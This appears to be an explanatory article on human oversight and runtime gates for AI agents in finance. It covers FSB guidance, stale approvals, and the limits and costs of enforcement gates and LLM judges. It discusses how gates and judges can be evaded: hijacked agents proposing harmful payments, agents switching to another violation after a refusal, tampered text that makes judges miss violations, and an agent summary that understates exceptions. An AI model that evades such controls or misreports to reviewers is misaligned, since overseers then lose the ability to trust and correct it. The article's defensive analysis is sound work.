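Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders, credit approvals and regulatory filings among the actions SAFR covers. A checkpoint can delay some of these much longer than others. A loan applicant will usually accept an hour's delay while someone reviews the file, but a trading order may be worthless after a second. A checkpoint for trading therefore has to decide almost everything automatically, as brokers' checks already do, while one for loans can refer decisions to a person much more often.

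SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie adds that it does not anticipate future guidance. A bank breaks no rule by ignoring it. But a claimant in a negligence case could cite the paper as evidence of the precautions that large financial firms consider reasonable.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft dated 10 June, covers all kinds of AI in all kinds of financial firm. It offers a "menu" of 12 practices and is not intended to set an international standard. The tenth concerns human oversight, which covers several arrangements, only some of which can stop a particular action before it happens.

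| FSB's term | What people do | Can it stop a particular action in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Yes |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when needed | Only if someone intervenes in time |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps them monitor | Only if the alert comes before the action |
| Human-in-command | Set the agent's autonomy and limits | Yes, if software enforces the limits |
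| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Only actions still to come |
| Contestability | Let customers appeal against a result | No |

The FSB's draft suggests that firms define which actions AI agents are prohibited from taking and which need a person's approval. It suggests further controls for agents that handle transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm could require approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, which the draft does not specify. It could also restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment.

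Two approvers help much less if one relies on the other. If each catches 80% of bad payments and they work independently, only 4% of bad payments get past both. If the second approver accepts nine in ten of the first's approvals without checking them, more than 18% get past both, compared with 20% for one approver alone.

The draft therefore recommends looking for "rubber-stamping", in which reviewers consistently approve an agent's proposals without changing them. This pattern is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. If one proposal in 100 is bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad proposals has only about a 1% chance of approving 500 in a row, so such a run strongly suggests that the reviewer has stopped reading. If one in 10,000 is bad, the same reviewer will approve 500 in a row about 96% of the time. A bank could check whether reviewers are reading the proposals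 by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

The FSB published its final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened the recommendations on agents after feedback on the draft and growing interest among financial firms. Policymakers had also become more worried about AI systems that get around safeguards, following incidents such as the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the final version, the FSB calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. InfoCom's Greek-language article *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that the degree of oversight should also reflect how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

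A trigger based on risk can catch more risky payments than one based on value alone, with fewer reviews. For example, an agent might make 1,000 payments a day, of which 50 exceed $10,000. Of these, 45 are regular payments, such as rent, to accounts the bank has often paid before. Another 20 payments are smaller but go to accounts it has never paid. A $10,000 trigger would send the 50 large payments to a person for review but miss all 20 smaller payments to new accounts. A trigger for any new account, and for large payments outside the regular pattern, would send only 25, including those 20. These triggers use facts that ordinary software can check, not the agent's own confidence.

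The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It adds that an agent's abilities can change if it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

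A bank should give each agent its own identity and limited authority, as it does with staff. But a clerk who has handled payments well for five years will probably keep doing so, whereas an agent's past performance may be a poor guide to how it behaves after an update. A bank may also run hundreds of copies of one agent, which will all make the same mistake at once. And the threat of dismissal does not restrain an agent as it does an employee.

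### The industry's objections

Financial firms mostly supported the FSB's approach because it left the details to them. The American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance, a trade body, generally backed the non-prescriptive draft, according to GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals*.

In a July response, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep its final report principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. It worried that national regulators might turn the report's examples of good practice into prescriptive rules. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that avoiding AI carries risks, such as missing fraud that better software would have detected.

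The firms have a reasonable case against fixed numbers. A $10,000 approval threshold could stop nearly every payment at a bank that serves large companies and almost none at a small lender. A rule written for today's agents may not suit the next generation. And if every payment needs a signature, the people signing may give each one little scrutiny.

But firms that choose their own limits have often chosen badly. Merrill Lynch's order limits were too loose to stop its worst errors, and Citigroup's London desk went nine years without a limit that New York already had. A regulator could address both concerns by requiring a particular kind of control, such as an enforced cap on an agent's total daily payments, and letting each firm set and justify the value. The US market access rule already works this way for brokers.

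The firms and the FSB agree more on the controls themselves. In its response, JPMorganChase listed the practices it had identified for governing its own agents, including defined authority, the minimum necessary access, enforcement while the agent runs, escalation of higher-risk actions, circuit breakers and human override. Nearly all of these have a counterpart in the FSB draft. The bank was still building this framework for more advanced agents, so the list describes its plans and is not yet evidence that the controls work.

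### An approval that goes out of date

A checkpoint can examine an action properly and still let through a bad one, because the facts may change before the action takes effect. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the insurer pays, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which only a senior reviewer may approve.

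The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer covers the claim. If the payment system checks only that an approval is on file, the insurer may pay $4,800 to a customer who is owed more, or pay $7,200 that nobody with the necessary authority has approved.

Checking the amount against the $5,000 limit again just before payment would catch this case, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. Their other example is harder. An agent handles an application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million, which needs a senior underwriter's approval under the insurer's rules. Software finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines in the documents, but the agent's summary mentions only "one material issue" and recommends acceptance. Relying on that summary, a junior underwriter approves the application, and the computer system allows it even though the junior has no authority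 to accept such a large risk.

A senior underwriter then reviews all three exceptions and gives approval. Before the insurer issues the policy, an inspector reports a fourth exception. A second check of the limit would find nothing wrong, because the amount has not changed and a genuine approval from the right person is on file. Software would detect the problem only if it compared the current facts with those on which the underwriter based the approval.

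Bhadane and colleagues propose a controller that makes this comparison. It keeps a log that systems can add to but not delete from. When it allows an action, it stores every fact and rule it used, such as the amount, the policy version and the approver's authority. If any of these later changes, the permission lapses and the controller has to decide again. The permission stays lapsed even if the old value returns, so a claim that rises from $4,800 to $7,200 and falls back to $4,800 still needs a new decision.

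There must also be no gap between the final check and the action. If the controller checks a claim at noon and the payment leaves half a second later, a new estimate could arrive in between. The controller therefore has to process any new information either before the check or after the payment. Railway interlocking deals with the same problem by locking the points before a train receives permission to move.

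This guarantee depends on four assumptions. Every important action must pass through the controller, with no other route to the payment system. New information must reach the log before the action that depends on it. Nobody may alter old records or rules. The final check must follow the strict order described above. If an estimate sits unread in an inbox, the second assumption fails, and the insurer will pay based on old facts even if the controller works perfectly.

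A valid payment can also happen twice. If the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may try again, and the second attempt will pass the check because nothing about the claim has changed. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference so that the payment system can detect and reject a repeat. Some outside systems do not support this, and staff then find the duplicate only when they reconcile the accounts.

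### A test on 42 scripted cases

Bhadane and colleagues tested their controller on 42 business cases they had written themselves. Each case was a fixed sequence of documents, approvals and proposed actions, with no live AI agent involved. They built failures into 27 cases and left the other 15 without any. They compared their controller with a system that checked each proposal only once.

| Result | Checked once | Checked again before the action |
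|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Actions that took effect but should not have, out of 23 | 15 | 1 |
| Proposals sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The controller let through one harmful action. The action was valid when it was sent, but the facts changed before the outside system completed it, and the insurer or bank would have had to compensate for it afterwards. The controller also held up one clean case, in which the amount changed but stayed within the same authority limit.

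The comparison favours the new controller by design, because the rival system could not detect a change. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a system that rechecked its rules just before each action could catch many of the same errors. Two of the four authors use email addresses at a domain named after run-time control, which suggests a commercial interest. The test confirms that the controller follows its specification, but provides little evidence about how many errors the controller would prevent in a working bank.

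A second experiment tested which changes should cancel a permission. The simplest policy, cancelling after any change to the file, led to 74 fresh decisions and five needless cancellations in five cases with many irrelevant changes (a new note on an unrelated matter would be one). Cancelling only after changes to facts used in the earlier decision led to no fresh decisions and no needless cancellations. This selective policy is riskier if someone forgets to list a relevant fact, because the old permission then stays in force after a change that should have cancelled it.

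### What a gate can guarantee

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines the limits of such gates mathematically. Its example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules. The assistant must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, exceed a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, or send anything after the user withdraws permission.

Software can apply the cap and the withdrawal rule exactly. Ray proves that a gate can enforce rules like these without ever blocking a permitted action, as long as every breach becomes definite at a particular action, which the gate can refuse. The gate must also be able to store whatever history the rule requires.

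A gate cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate must allow or refuse it before it is clear whether the confirmation will come. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation arrives, it cannot take the money back. If it refuses, it may block a payment that somebody would have confirmed. A bank can avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment, which a gate can enforce.

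If its rules are complicated, a bank may also be unable to check whether a new rule can ever trigger. Ray shows that if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can determine this in every case. Running totals that only rise, such as those used to enforce a daily cap for each recipient, avoid the problem if the rules compare them only with fixed limits.

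No exact test can determine whether an email contains personal data, so for this rule a gate has to rely on a judge, usually another language model, that estimates how likely a violation is. A strict judge blocks more harmless emails, and a lenient one misses more harmful ones. The information available limits how good the trade-off between these errors can be, and no combination of judges that see the same information can exceed that limit. A second model that reads the same email may therefore help a poor judge, but only up to the limit. Looking up the recipient in the customer database might allow a better trade-off, because it adds information.

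Small error rates also add up over many actions. If a gate misses each violation with probability β, and an agent proposes *H* violations, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − β)^*H*

With β at 5%, a hijacked agent that proposes 20 harmful payments has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the gate. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but the judge may miss one type of harmful payment every time.

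To keep the risk for the whole task at 5%, the bank can divide that figure by the number of actions and aim to miss no more than 0.25% of violations at each one. It can set the judge's threshold with conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses a sample of known violations and requires few assumptions about the judge. Even if the judge makes no errors on the sample, the standard version of the method needs at least 399 violations to support a 0.25% limit. Few banks will have that many real examples of harmful payments by their own agents, and with fewer, the method supports only blocking every action.

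Ray found this when he tested 23 judges on 97 harmless instructions and 35 harmful ones, using half the examples at a time to set the threshold. At a target miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything. Sample size alone probably explains this, because the method needs at least 19 harmful examples for that target, and half of 35 is at most 18. At a target of 10%, a judge built on Google's Gemma 2 model missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

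The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the ones in the sample. In a separate test, tampering with the text shown to the judges made 8 of the 11 miss more violations.

### A gate on a working agent

Blocking an action can change what an agent does next. Ray describes two imaginary agents that behave identically when nothing stops them. After a refusal, one gives up safely and the other tries a different violation. The difference does not appear in recordings made without a gate, so a bank has to test an agent and its gate together.

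Ray did this with a small language model on tasks that were not specific to finance. Each task included an attempt to misdirect the agent. He ran 949 tasks without a gate and 949 with each of two gates.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Share of agent's calls blocked | – | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate stopped about nine-tenths of the successful attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks, or 1.7 fewer for each attack stopped. That would be worthwhile for a bank if a successful attack emptied an account. But every task in the test included an attack, which would be very unusual in ordinary work. If attackers targeted one task in 1,000 and the gate interfered as much with the rest, the bank would complete about 1,700 fewer tasks for each attack stopped.

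The lighter gate reduced successful attacks by too little to rule out chance. When Ray compared 389 tasks one by one, the lighter gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. The corresponding numbers for the strict gate were 34 and 5. A bank that counted only the attacks its gate stopped would overestimate the protection.

The agent in this test completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate. With a stronger agent and a better judge, the gate might reduce task completion much less. But even a better judge could not match the certainty of an exact cap on payments, so a bank should write as many of its limits as possible as exact rules and use the judge for the rest.

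### The cost of human review

When neither an exact rule nor a judge can settle a case, a person has to review it. In the replay by Bhadane and colleagues, checking approvals again raised the share of proposals sent to a person from about 12% to 33%. Most of their cases contained a failure, so a working bank should see lower rates, but reviewers can cost more than the software even when they review few cases.

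The table assumes an agent that handles 10,000 actions a day at a computing cost of 10 cents each. A review takes five minutes and costs $4. The last two rows use the exact rates from the replay.

| Share sent to a person | Staff hours a day | Cost of review a day | Review as a share of running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | $400 | 29% |
| 5% | 42 | $2,000 | 67% |
| 11.6% | 97 | $4,640 | 82% |
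| 32.6% | 272 | $13,040 | 93% |

At the 11.6% rate, halving the price of the AI model would cut the total cost by 9%, while halving the number of reviews would cut it by 41%. Managers under pressure to save money will therefore look first at what triggers a review. They may raise the thresholds, or give each reviewer less time, which encourages rubber-stamping.

Firms can drop some human reviews without losing protection. If the controller holds a claim because a document is missing, software can ask the customer for it without involving a reviewer. A change that leaves a claim within the same authority limit may need only an automatic recheck. The FSB also expects AI to take over some of the monitoring as firms use more agents. This lowers the cost, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors.

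Going from 11.6% to 32.6% in the table costs an extra $8,400 a day. A bank would recover this if the additional reviews prevented one $8,400 mistake in each day's 10,000 actions.

### Who answers for the agent

The FSB draft leaves ultimate accountability with the financial firm and the people in charge, even when machines do most of the monitoring. It recommends recording who is responsible at each stage of an agent's use and assigning the monitoring to people who did not design the system.

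Many firms will buy their agents from a supplier. The draft advises them to negotiate rights to obtain information, conduct audits and terminate the contract, and to ask how the supplier will oversee its own updates. According to the FSB, the documents that developers publish about their models may describe how a system was built and what it can do without explaining how a bank can connect it safely to its own systems.

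If the insurer pays the $7,200 claim on the old approval, its record may help to show who made the mistake. The insurer could claim for breach of contract if the supplier promised that its agent would check for changes before each payment. But the supplier has a good defence if the log shows that the insurer's staff entered the new estimate an hour after the payment. An insurer that pays too little still owes the customer the difference, even if it recovers nothing from the supplier.
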